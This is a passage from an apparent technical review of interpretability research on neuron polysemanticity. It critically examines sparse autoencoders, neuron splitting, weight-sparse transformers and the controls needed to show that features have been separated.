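Pach and colleagues also trained wider SAEs. These are the results for a Matryoshka SAE on the last layer, which has 768 units. The latents in a Matryoshka SAE form nested groups, and the smaller groups are trained to rebuild the activations without the rest.

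| Latents per original unit | Average score | Highest score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.91 | −0.07 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 1.00 | −0.12 |

The best latent scores higher as the SAE gets wider, but the average latent scores lower in the widest SAE than in the narrowest. The highest score is a poor summary because it comes from a single latent, and a larger dictionary is more likely to contain an extreme one. The lowest score falls as the highest rises, which we would expect if some latents in the widest SAE were active for only a few images. A latent that activates for only two photographs scores close to 1 if they are nearly identical and can score below 0 if they are very different.

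People mostly agreed with the score when it differed greatly between two units. Pach and colleagues showed participants on Mechanical Turk the 16 images that most activated each unit in a pair, and asked which set was more focused on the same thing. Across 1,000 pairs, the majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was about 56%, little better than guessing, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and above 90% for the largest differences. The average gap between the original units and the latents of an autoencoder of the same width was about 0.15 at most, and people agreed with the score only about two thirds of the time for pairs that differed by 0.1 to 0.2.

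The score is also lower for units with one broad meaning. Pach and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE on photographs of living things. The three latents in its first and most general group averaged 0.06, while those in the last and most specialised group averaged 0.24. A latent for birds in general would respond to more varied images than a latent for one family of birds, but it would not be more polysemantic.

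Greater sparsity raised the scores overall, but the SAE then explained less of the variation in the layer's activations. It explained 31% with one latent active per image, about 67% with 20 (the main setting), and 75% with 50. The third left unexplained at the main setting is still in the network, but the latents' counts miss any responses there.

### Splitting a neuron by its inputs

Another way to get units with fewer meanings is to keep the neurons and split them. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, assume that a neuron with two meanings receives them through different circuits, so each meaning should depend on different neurons in the layer below. For each input, PURE estimates how much every lower neuron i contributes to the activation of neuron k:

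Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂Aₖ/∂Aᵢ

A lower neuron's contribution to an upper neuron is the lower neuron's activation multiplied by the rate at which the upper neuron's activation changes with it. Suppose the neuron that responds to cats and cars receives input from a fur detector and a wheel detector, each with a weight of 1. A cat that activates the fur detector at 3 and a car that activates the wheel detector at 3 both produce an activation of 3, but the contributions from the fur and wheel detectors are (3, 0) for the cat and (0, 3) for the car.

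PURE calculates these contributions for the 100 images that activate a neuron most and clusters them with k-means. Each cluster becomes a "virtual neuron". PURE then calculates the contributions for each new image and assigns it to the nearest cluster. PURE doesn't rebuild the layer's activations, so it has no reconstruction error.

PURE works on ordinary neurons. In ResNet-50, it separated one neuron's images into printed letters and orcas, and another's into badgers and hot dogs with ketchup and mustard. Any division of a neuron's images into two groups, even a random one, reduces the number of images per unit, so a lower count would not be evidence that PURE works. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues instead compared PURE with a method that makes the same number of clusters from the activations of the whole layer. Measured with CLIP embeddings, the images within PURE's clusters were more alike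 and the clusters were further apart. This held for three sizes of ResNet and for two to five clusters.

The experimenter still has to choose the number of clusters, and splitting a monosemantic neuron produces two virtual neurons with the same meaning. This may be common. The researchers divided each neuron's images in two and saw a large improvement for only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons in ResNet-50's penultimate layer. They judge most neurons to be rather monosemantic.

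CLIP is also an imperfect way to judge the results. One neuron seems to respond to triangular shapes, which occur in both dogs' ears and toy windmills, but CLIP embeddings put the dogs and the windmills in separate clusters, as if the neuron had two meanings. One way to check such cases is to compare the contributions from the layer below. If both kinds of image activate the neuron through the same lower neurons, that is a good reason to count them as one meaning.

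## How do the counts change when the network itself is reshaped?

SAEs and PURE give a layer new units without changing its neurons. Researchers can also try to lower the neurons' own counts by training the network differently or changing its connections. The counts then describe the units the network computes with, and there is no reconstruction error. But the reshaped network may perform worse or need more compute to run, and some of these changes lower the counts regardless of what the network learns.

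### Equal loss, different counts

This approach goes back to a toy model that Jermyn and colleagues built in 2022, in which 512 features reach 1,024 neurons through 64 numbers. They trained several copies with different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. All the copies reached the same loss, but low learning rates produced many polysemantic neurons and higher ones produced many monosemantic neurons, which respond to a single feature. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron (by the strict cut-off of r above 0.999) and five had two, for a total of 513 monosemantic neurons, about half of the layer.

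Two networks can therefore do a task equally well with very different counts. The number of monosemantic neurons changed little after the loss levelled off, so Jermyn and colleagues tentatively suggest that the networks had settled into separate solutions with no path of equal loss between them.

A second neuron for the same feature makes the network's output more accurate when the feature is strong. A ReLU neuron's output, plotted against its feature's strength, is a line with one bend. With one neuron, the network uses the bend to ignore weak readings and has to fit all the stronger ones with a single straight line. A second neuron adds another bend at a strength of about 0.8, above which the output follows the true strength more closely.

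### Negative biases

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, which lower the number of features a neuron responds to. In a simplified example, every feature's direction has length 1 and a neuron's weights point along its own feature's direction. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√64, or 0.125, and the overlap is equally likely to be positive or negative. Without a bias, the neuron responds to its own feature with 1 and weakly to about half of the other 511. A bias of −0.4 reduces the response to its own feature to 0.6 and eliminates almost all the other responses.

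The weights are identical in both cases, so the features' directions overlap equally. The bias lowers the count, and it also keeps the weak responses, which are interference, out of the network's output. With about eight features active at a time, the combined interference in this example would exceed 0.4 on only 2–3% of inputs.

Jermyn and colleagues used this to produce monosemantic networks on purpose, by starting all the biases near −1. The typical input to a neuron is initially only about 1/8, so no neuron activates and training cannot adjust the weights. They therefore let the biases shrink slowly towards zero until neurons began to activate, and stopped the shrinking halfway through training. The resulting networks were highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with about the same loss as before. Penalising the neurons' total activation, as SAEs do with their latents, produced a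 similar number of monosemantic neurons but a slightly higher loss.

Starting from negative biases made no visible difference to the loss in layers with 16 to 128 neurons. It made the loss slightly worse with 256 to 512 neurons, and slightly better with more neurons than features. Jermyn and colleagues take this as weak evidence that polysemanticity compensates for having too few neurons. The method also relies on features being rare. When a typical input contained about 128 features, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no neurons were monosemantic.

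### The neurons that stayed polysemantic

Even the networks trained this way contained 65 neurons with positive biases, which responded to a large share of the features. The number of these neurons was close to the number of input dimensions, with 33 for 32 dimensions and 130 for 128.

Jermyn and colleagues worked out that the polysemantic neurons correct a small error in the monosemantic neurons' output. The monosemantic neurons give zero for weak readings, but some of these readings come from real features, so the best estimate is slightly above zero. The polysemantic neurons together add this correction, which for most features is between 9% and 16% of the feature's strength. The correction is roughly the same for every feature, so the polysemantic neurons need to respond to nearly all of them.

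The number of neurons is close to 64 because the correction is almost linear, and a linear function of a 64-dimensional input needs no more than about 64 neurons. The positive biases keep those neurons in the range where a ReLU is linear. Jermyn and colleagues could not explain the small excess over 64.

The neurons with the highest counts in these networks thus shared a simple function, which their individual counts do not indicate. In the networks trained without negative starting biases, Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what the polysemantic neurons did.

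Adding neurons made the networks more monosemantic but increased the computation needed to run them. To offset this, Jermyn and colleagues tried removing connections at random before training. Removing even a modest number raised the loss so much that fully connected networks did better for the same amount of computation.

### Splitting neurons

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, had more success by removing connections halfway through training. They replace each neuron with several copies and divide its inputs among them without overlap. Every copy keeps the original bias and outgoing weights. Because this adds outgoing weights, they remove the smallest weights in the network until the number of nonzero weights is the same as before.

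The split changes what the network computes. Suppose a neuron has no bias, and one half of its inputs contributes 3 while the other contributes −2. The original neuron has an activation of 1, but the two copies have activations of 3 and 0. Kong and colleagues therefore train the network further after splitting it, and give the unsplit network the same amount of extra training.

One test of the method used a logic task in which the features are known. Each input gives the values of 32 variables, arranged in eight groups of four called clauses. The answer is yes if all four variables in at least one clause are true. A true variable enters the network as a number between 3 and 3.5, and a false one as a number between 0 and 0.5. The answer is yes for half of the examples, so guessing scores 50%.

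Kong and colleagues treat each clause as a feature. A neuron can detect a clause if it has a weight of 1 for each of the clause's four variables, a weight of 0 for all other variables and a bias of −11. Four true variables add up to at least 12, while three true and one false add up to at most 11. Like the AND neuron described by Hänni and colleagues, this neuron does not respond to any variable alone, so its response count has to be a count of clauses.

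A network with eight neurons reached an accuracy of 78.7%. Splitting each neuron in two raised this to 99.4% when each clause's variables stayed together, and to 88.7% when the split was random. In this illustrative example, the network was trained for 1,000 passes through the data before the split and 1,000 after it, instead of the usual 25. In the shorter experiments, splitting by clause again did best, and random splitting often beat the original network.

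The original network had enough neurons to solve the task perfectly, using eight like the one just described, one per clause, but training did not find that solution. Kong and colleagues suggest that collisions make it harder to find. A collision is a neuron connected to all the variables of two different clauses, so training may push it in conflicting directions.

They estimate how much splitting reduces collisions when each copy's connections are random. With α copies of each neuron, a copy has a fraction 1/α of the connections. If each clause has k variables, the chance that one copy is connected to all 2k variables of a given pair of clauses is about (1/α)²ᵏ. There are α times as many neurons, so

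collisions after ÷ collisions before ≈ α · (1/α)²ᵏ = 1/α²ᵏ⁻¹

With two copies and four variables per clause, collisions fall to about 1/128 of their original number. This estimate assumes many variables, and the fall is larger with only 32. In that case, the original eight neurons have 224 collisions, one for each neuron and each of the 28 pairs of clauses, and the expected number after the split is about 0.5.

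However, a random split can leave a clause with no neuron connected to all four of its variables. Kong and colleagues show that this is unlikely when there are enough neurons. To keep the risk of missing any of eight clauses to 5%, their formula requires about 41 neurons before the split, but the example has eight. On average, a random split of eight neurons would leave three or four of the eight clauses without such a neuron, which may be why random splitting did so much worse than splitting by clause.

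### What falls by construction

A neuron can respond only to inputs it is connected to. Splitting each neuron into copies with half its connections limits each copy to 16 of the 32 variables, even before any further training. The fall in collisions also results from the connections alone. Both reductions would happen even if the split ruined the network, so neither is evidence that the network has learned to separate its features.

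Kong and colleagues also measured capacity, the fraction of a dimension devoted to each feature, and the cosine similarity between the neurons' weights. They averaged the results over five networks with eight clauses and eight original neurons.

| Network | Total capacity | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.94 | 0.29 |
| Split by clause | 6.98 | 0.15 |
| Split at random | 6.85 | 0.17 |

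The total capacity of eight clauses cannot exceed 8, and the average rose from about 0.5 to nearly 0.9. Kong and colleagues present this as direct evidence that the features are less entangled. But both measures would improve without any learning. Two neurons with identical weights for all 32 variables have a cosine similarity of 1. If each keeps a random half of its weights, they share about eight of their 16 inputs, and the similarity falls to 0.5. Capacity rises because there are more dimensions. Eight random directions of equal length have a total capacity of about 4.5 in 8 dimensions, 5.7 in 16 and 6.6 in 32.

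Accuracy is better evidence, because removing connections does not automatically raise it. Kong and colleagues also tested whether the clauses can be recovered from the weights, by grouping variables with similar weights and comparing the groups with the true clauses. In every configuration they tried, the groups matched the clauses better in networks split by clause than in the original ones. This is encouraging, but the split itself makes a match more likely, since it always keeps the variables of one clause together and often separates variables from different clauses. Randomly split networks would be a fairer test. Kong and colleagues describe this part of their work as preliminary.

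### Splitting neurons in image classifiers

For photographs, Kong and colleagues had to infer groups of related inputs from the similarity of their weights, and they kept each group together when they split the neurons. This worked no better than splitting at random. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a classifier with eight neurons that received CLIP embeddings was 57.8% accurate. Splitting by the inferred groups raised accuracy to 65.7%, and splitting at random raised it to 65.9%. Two other image sets gave similar results.

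Kong and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes mainly from reducing collisions, not from assigning each input to the right neuron, and that their grouping probably did not find the true features. If it didn't, the experiment does not test whether splitting by true features would do better on photographs, as it did on the logic task.

They also tested whether the copies need separate inputs. In a control, each copy had as many connections as in the ordinary split, but its connections were chosen independently, so copies of the same neuron could share inputs. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100.

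| Original neurons | No split | Random split, separate inputs | Control, overlapping inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.9% | 51.0% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.8% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.8% | 78.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.1% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the gains come specifically from giving the copies separate inputs. This fits the results for 32 or more neurons, where the control did slightly worse than no split, but the gains there are under one point. With four neurons, where the gain is largest, the control did just as well, and with eight it produced seven of the eight points gained.

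Even the remaining difference may have little to do with collisions. The control discards some information, because an input can be missing from every copy. If two copies each keep a random half of the weights, a quarter of the original weights are missing from both. The estimate of how far collisions fall also applies to the control, because it does not require separate inputs.

The large gains in small networks could also have a simpler explanation. A classifier with four neurons has to calculate its scores for 100 classes from only four numbers. Splitting the neurons gives it more numbers, which could help even if each neuron still responded to a mixture of features. This would also explain why the gains almost vanish in wide layers. The higher accuracy on photographs is therefore weak evidence that the neurons have become less polysemantic.

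### Transformers with sparse weights

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied a similar idea to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

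Gao and colleagues measured the size of circuits rather than response counts. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string in code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it when every other unit was held at its average activation, then counted the connections within that set. At the same overall loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary one.

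The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the model uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second. Gao and colleagues found that some, but not all, of the units in this circuit had the same meaning throughout the training data. In the circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several units that also did other things.

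A response count for these models would be low partly because of how they were built. Besides limiting the weights, Gao and colleagues allowed only a quarter of the units at each point in the model to be active at once, so the average neuron can be active for at most a quarter of inputs. They also found that sparser weights made activations in the hidden state more concentrated, as measured by kurtosis. This finding is more informative because they did not limit the number of active entries in the hidden state.

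A small circuit also may not show what its neurons do in the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits were smaller. But one unit that was negative for female names in an isolated circuit was positive for male names in the full model. The search also found a circuit of about 30 units for a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". Drori blames the method of finding circuits, not the sparse training. This is a reason to count a neuron's responses to the probe inputs in the full model.

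Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did test full models, but studied single weights instead of neurons. They set one weight to zero, found where in the text this changed the model's predictions, and had another language model write a rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect, covered no more than half of the text, and worked reliably on new text.

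| Model | Nonzero weights that passed |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most useful because they have the same architecture. Single weights tend to have larger effects in sparse models, which could make those weights easier to describe, but Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that the sparse models still did better among weights with effects of similar size. Even so, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models failed the test. Some of these may have several unrelated uses, while others may have a single use that the rule didn't capture.

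The main drawback of sparse weights is the extra computation they require. Making the weights sparser worsens the predictions of a model of fixed size. A larger model can make up for this, but Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. They had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and do not expect such models to match the most capable ones. As an alternative, they have begun training sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with extra layers that translate between the two. In an early test, changing the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark made the ordinary model much more likely to choose the other mark.

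## Can the count fall without the features being separated?

A neuron's response count can fall without its features being separated. Cutting the neuron's connections necessarily lowers its count, and units in a larger set overlap less by chance. Ordinary SAE training can also lower the counts in ways that leave the features as mixed as before, or more mixed.

### Weak responses and rare ones

The easiest way to lower a count is to silence weak responses, as negative biases did in the toy models of Jermyn and colleagues. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes each latent by the set of inputs that activate it. The inputs that activate a ReLU latent or a ReLU neuron all lie on one side of a flat boundary, and a more negative bias moves that boundary without rotating it.

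Suppose a latent has a weight of 1 for cats and 0.6 for cars. With no bias, it responds to both. With a bias of −0.7, it responds to a cat with 0.3 and to a car with 0, so its count falls from two to one. But a photograph that contains both a cat and a car gives 0.9, three times the response to a cat alone. The car still interferes with the latent's response to the cat, and an experimenter who presents one concept at a time will not notice.

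A TopK SAE keeps only the K highest-scoring latents for each input, so a latent's count also depends on the other latents' scores. Zhang and colleagues point out that a latent with a positive score stays inactive if enough others score higher. Adding latents to the SAE could therefore lower an existing latent's count even if its own weights and bias stayed the same.

Rarely active units look selective by their response counts, as they do by the separability score. Suppose a latent responds to inputs at random, and the probe inputs come from ten equally common concepts. If it responds to one input, its count of concepts is 1. The expected count is 1.9 after two responses and 4.1 after five. It takes about twenty responses for the expected count to reach 8.8 and make the lack of any pattern obvious. A latent that is active for one token in 100,000 will respond about once in a test on 100,000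 tokens, so it will look monosemantic even if its responses are random.

### What the autoencoder leaves out

The latents' counts also miss any feature that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how many features can go missing this way. They made artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. The most common features were up to 20,000 times as frequent as the rarest. They then trained four types of SAE, each with the right size (3,200 latents) and sparsity (about 20 active at a time).

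All four types explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three recovered only 7–9% of the features, as measured by how closely any latent's direction matched each feature's. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones.

These figures are less contradictory than they look because the features' frequencies vary so widely. The most common 9% of the features account for about 59% of all feature activity, so an SAE can reconstruct most of the activity without representing most of the features. An experimenter who tested such an SAE might find a clean latent for each of the 290 or so most common features. The other 2,900 would rarely occur in the probe inputs, so the experimenter could easily miss their absence from the SAE.

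Good reconstruction doesn't even guarantee that the SAE has found the common features. When Korznikov and colleagues made all 3,200 features equally frequent, one type of SAE explained about 67% of the variation but recovered only three features. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the 3,200, so it was possible to recover nearly all of them.

### Splitting and absorption

An SAE can also lower the counts by dividing one concept among several latents, which researchers call feature splitting. Suppose a small SAE has one latent for dogs that responds to photographs of 100 breeds, so its count by breed is 100. If a larger SAE has ten dog latents that each respond to ten breeds, the average count falls to 10, even though the original latent had a single meaning and there was nothing to separate.

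Splitting can also separate a real mixture, but Zhang and colleagues prove that it doesn't always work. Suppose an input from another concept lies on the line between two inputs from the target concept. Any ReLU latent that is active for both target inputs is also active for the one between them, because all three are on the same side of its boundary. So no set of latents can single out the target concept by all being active at once, however many latents the SAE has. Zhang and colleagues expect this problem particularly with concepts within concepts, such as dogs within animals.

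Nested concepts also lead to absorption, in which a latent does not activate on some instances of its own concept. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) credits David Chanin and co-authors with showing that SAEs become sparser through absorption.

Suppose a layer represents "animal" and "dog" along two perpendicular directions of length 1, and a photograph of a dog produces the sum of the two. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents, with a total activation of 2. If the dog latent points along the sum, it can reconstruct the photograph's activations by itself, with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). Limiting the number of active latents and penalizing their total activation both favour this solution. The animal latent then only has to respond to other animals, and it can learn a negative weight on the dog direction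 that keeps it inactive for dogs.

If the probe inputs show cats, dogs and horses, the animal latent's count falls from three to two because it no longer responds to dogs. It looks more selective but is a worse detector of animals. The dog latent still has a count of one, although its direction has changed from "dog" to a mixture of "dog" and "animal". Switching off the animal latent to remove the concept of an animal would therefore leave that concept intact for every dog.

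### Merged concepts

An SAE sometimes merges two concepts that often occur together into one latent. Chanin and co-authors call this hedging. Mencattini and colleagues work out exactly when merging is worthwhile for an SAE with three concepts to represent and two latents, both of which can be active at once.

Suppose the concepts i, j and k are sand, sea and trees in a set of photographs. Each is either present or absent, and their directions are perpendicular. If i is the least common, the best SAE with one concept per latent has one latent for j and one for k, and always omits i. The alternative SAE has one latent that adds both i and j when both are present, and another for k. The error for a photograph is the number of concepts the SAE gets wrong. The probabilities in this table are invented.

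| Concepts present | Probability | Error with separate latents for j and k | Error with i and j merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Sand only (i) | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Sea only (j) | 0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Trees only (k) | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Sand and sea (ij) | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Sand and trees (ik) | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| Sea and trees (jk) | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| All three (ijk) | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average error** | | **0.45** | **0.25** |

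Merging removes an error whenever i and j are both present, and adds one whenever j is present without i. It therefore lowers the average error if

p(ij) + p(ijk) > p(j) + p(jk)

where p(ij) is the probability that i and j are present and k is not. In the example, the left side is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 and the right side is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so merging wins by 0.20. Put more simply, merging pays when more than half of the photographs that contain j also contain i. Here, 70% of the photographs with sea also have sand. The merged SAE is even slightly sparser, with 0.85 latents active on average instead of 1.

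The response counts move in the wrong direction. If the experimenter presents one concept at a time, the separate latents for sea and trees each have a count of one. The merged latent needs both sand and sea, so it responds to neither alone and has a count of zero. The SAE has lowered the average count from 1 to 0.5 by merging two concepts.

If the merged latent instead responded whenever either sand or sea was present, its count would be two. The error in this model would be the same, because adding an absent concept increases the error as much as omitting a present one. A latent that mixes two concepts can therefore have a count of zero or two, depending only on its threshold.

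Mencattini and colleagues argue that merging depends on how often concepts occur together, and that earlier accounts were wrong to attribute it to correlation. Their condition supports this. If sand appeared in 60% of photographs whether or not they showed the sea, the two would be uncorrelated, but merging them would still be beneficial. And two concepts that each occur in 1% of inputs, and together in 0.4%, have a correlation of about 0.39 but would stay separate, since only 40% of the inputs with one contain the other. However, the two accounts nearly agree for the rare features that SAEs are supposed to find, because when two such features are equally common, the condition is roughly that their correlation exceeds 0.5.

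The condition is exact only for this small model, in which the SAE has fewer latents than there are concepts. Real SAEs are much wider than the layers they describe, but nobody knows whether they have more latents than the layer has features. The model also assumes the concepts have perpendicular directions, so it leaves out superposition, which is the main reason for using SAEs.

### Sparsity, reconstruction and polysemanticity

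The merged latent is an example of a wider conflict. Mencattini and colleagues describe an SAE by three quantities: rate (R), the average number of active latents; distortion (D), the average squared error of the reconstruction; and a measure of polysemanticity (P). To calculate P, they match each latent to the known concept closest to it in direction, take 1 minus the square of the cosine similarity between the two, and average the result over all latents. The result is 0 for a latent that points exactly along one concept and 0.5 for one that points halfway between two perpendicular concepts.

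According to the paper's central theorem, a stricter limit on D or P can never lower the smallest R that an SAE can achieve. Likewise, for a fixed limit on R, a stricter limit on P can never lower the smallest achievable D. Both results hold because a stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, so the best of them cannot improve. The theorem is therefore very general, but it does not show that monosemantic latents require a higher R or D.

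Mencattini and colleagues show that, in the simple model with perpendicular concepts, R and D add up to the average number of concepts present if an SAE has one concept per latent and no redundant or false responses. In the example with sand, sea and trees, that is 1.00 + 0.45 = 1.45. The merged SAE's total is only 0.85 + 0.25 = 1.10. To match its error of 0.25, an SAE with one concept per latent would need a third latent and an average of at least 1.20 active latents.

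They also trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, and penalized polysemanticity with varying strength. As the theorem predicts, the SAEs with lower polysemanticity had worse combinations of sparsity and error. In another small example, an SAE that started nearly monosemantic became polysemantic during training as its error fell.

### An audit of the usual measures

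Nobody can calculate P for a real language model, because the true concepts are unknown. Researchers use substitute measures, many from a collection called SAEBench. Mencattini and colleagues argue that any good substitute should satisfy their theorem, and they tested nine of these measures on SAEs that other researchers had trained on activations from Gemma models.

They looked at every pair of SAEs in which one had fewer active latents than the other without more error, or less error without more active latents. They reasoned that the better SAE should be at least as polysemantic as the other, since it met stricter limits. They counted a pair as inverted if the measure rated the better SAE as less polysemantic. Random ratings would invert about half of the pairs.

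| Measure | What it tests | Inverted pairs, TopK SAEs | Inverted pairs, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts when it is active | 89% | 99% |
| Absorption | Whether latents are silent on instances of their own concept | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | Whether several latents share one concept | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | Whether very few latents suffice to recognise a labelled concept | 35% | 71% |

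Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no widely used measure clearly tracks polysemanticity, and that automated interpretability, the most expensive one, does worst.

The audit doesn't justify this conclusion. The theorem compares the best possible SAEs under two sets of limits, whereas the audit compares trained SAEs, which may not be the best possible. A well-trained SAE could easily be sparser, more accurate and less polysemantic than a barely trained one, and the audit would then count even a perfect measure of polysemanticity as inverted.

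Pairs of this kind are probably common. Among well-trained SAEs of the same type and width, fewer active latents usually mean more error, so neither SAE in a pair is better on both sparsity and error. A pair can qualify for the audit only if one SAE has another advantage, such as more latents or better training, which could also make its latents easier to interpret. A result of 89% could mean that automated interpretability is misleading, or that better SAEs are better in several ways. Mencattini and colleagues say their audit is not a definitive measurement of interpretability, but they still treat an inverted pair as a failure of the measure.

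A fairer audit would use SAEs whose true features are known. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin does this with synthetic data, and also checks how much each score changes when the same SAE is retested with a different random seed and whether the score distinguishes stages of training. Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal each fail more than one of these checks. The first tests whether removing latents affects only the intended concept, and the second tests whether removing latents stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue. Chanin recommends against using either to evaluate SAEs.

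### Networks that have learned nothing

Low counts and clear descriptions can also come from the data rather than the network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights and 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some copies had their weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. In one version, they kept the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input) and randomised everything else.

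For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 randomly chosen latents, then used each description to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores on these judgments overlapped for the trained and random networks. In a control that replaced each token's embedding with new noise at every occurrence, the scores were close to chance.

The difference between the random networks and the control suggests that a latent can learn to detect a token because a random network still gives that token the same starting point each time. Heap and colleagues show in a simplified case that multiplying by a random matrix changes the features' directions but leaves the same sparse features in the activations. They also find some evidence that random networks make their activations sparser, but they do not settle which effect matters more.

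They then measured how widely each latent's strongest activations were spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if later layers represent more abstract features. In random networks, it tended to be lower and did not grow with depth. A count of distinct tokens would therefore tend to make the random network look more monosemantic than the trained one, which is a strong reason not to treat a low count as evidence of what a network has learned.

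The result has limits. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also mention a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, may not be rare in the way words are. They claim only that average scores fail to show the difference between SAEs on trained and random networks, not that SAEs find nothing more in trained ones.

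According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others replied that the findings are valid but that the method of generating and scoring descriptions partly explains them. This fits the evidence on single tokens. If the method gives a high score to any latent with a simple description, a detector for the word "the" can score as well as a detector for an abstract idea.

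### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues later tried the opposite control, keeping the trained network and randomising parts of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the encoder's directions, which largely determine when each latent is active, at random values. In another, they did the same to the decoder's directions, which determine what each latent adds to the reconstruction. In a third, the decoder's directions could change during training, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction.

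These results are for one type of SAE with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Guessing would score 0.50 on sparse probing. Causal editing tests whether changing the latents can, for example, change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan without changing the language it gives for Paris.

| SAE | Variation explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
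|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE whose decoder stayed near its random initialization also scored 0.88 for automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the usual measures are not enough to confirm that an SAE has found meaningful features.

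The paper's claim that the partly random SAEs match the trained ones is too strong. Across its three sets of experiments, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variation in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for sparse probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing, even though each comparison used only three training runs.

The version that came closest is also much less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so training could still make the latents much more similar to a feature than random directions are. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a latent has practically no chance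 of reaching a similarity of 0.8 to a given feature, but a latent may not need to be that close to be useful.

For response counts, the random encoder is the most relevant control, because it fixes each latent's direction at random and lets training adjust only the activation threshold. About 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 for automated interpretability, which means they had reasonably good descriptions despite their random directions. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90, so learning the directions clearly helps. With 160 of 73,728 latents active at a time, the average latent responds to only about 0.2% of inputs, and inputs at the extreme end of a random direction may well have something in common.

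### Controls for a before-and-after comparison

To show that a method has separated a network's features, an experimenter should compare two sets of units that differ only in their directions. The sets should have the same number of units, and each unit should be active as often as its counterpart in the other set. Matching only the average rate is not enough, because rates vary widely within an SAE. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that several studies have found latents active on more than 10%, or even 50%, of tokens, far above the average. The experimenter can pair each neuron with a latent and set the neuron's threshold so that both are active for the same share of inputs. Shuffling each unit's activations among the inputs then gives the count expected from a meaningless unit with the same activation rate.

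The experimenter should also repeat the whole procedure with a random network and with a random encoder. If the counts fall just as far in the random network, the fall is not evidence about what the trained network has learned. If they fall just as far with a random encoder, training the latents' directions did not contribute to the fall.

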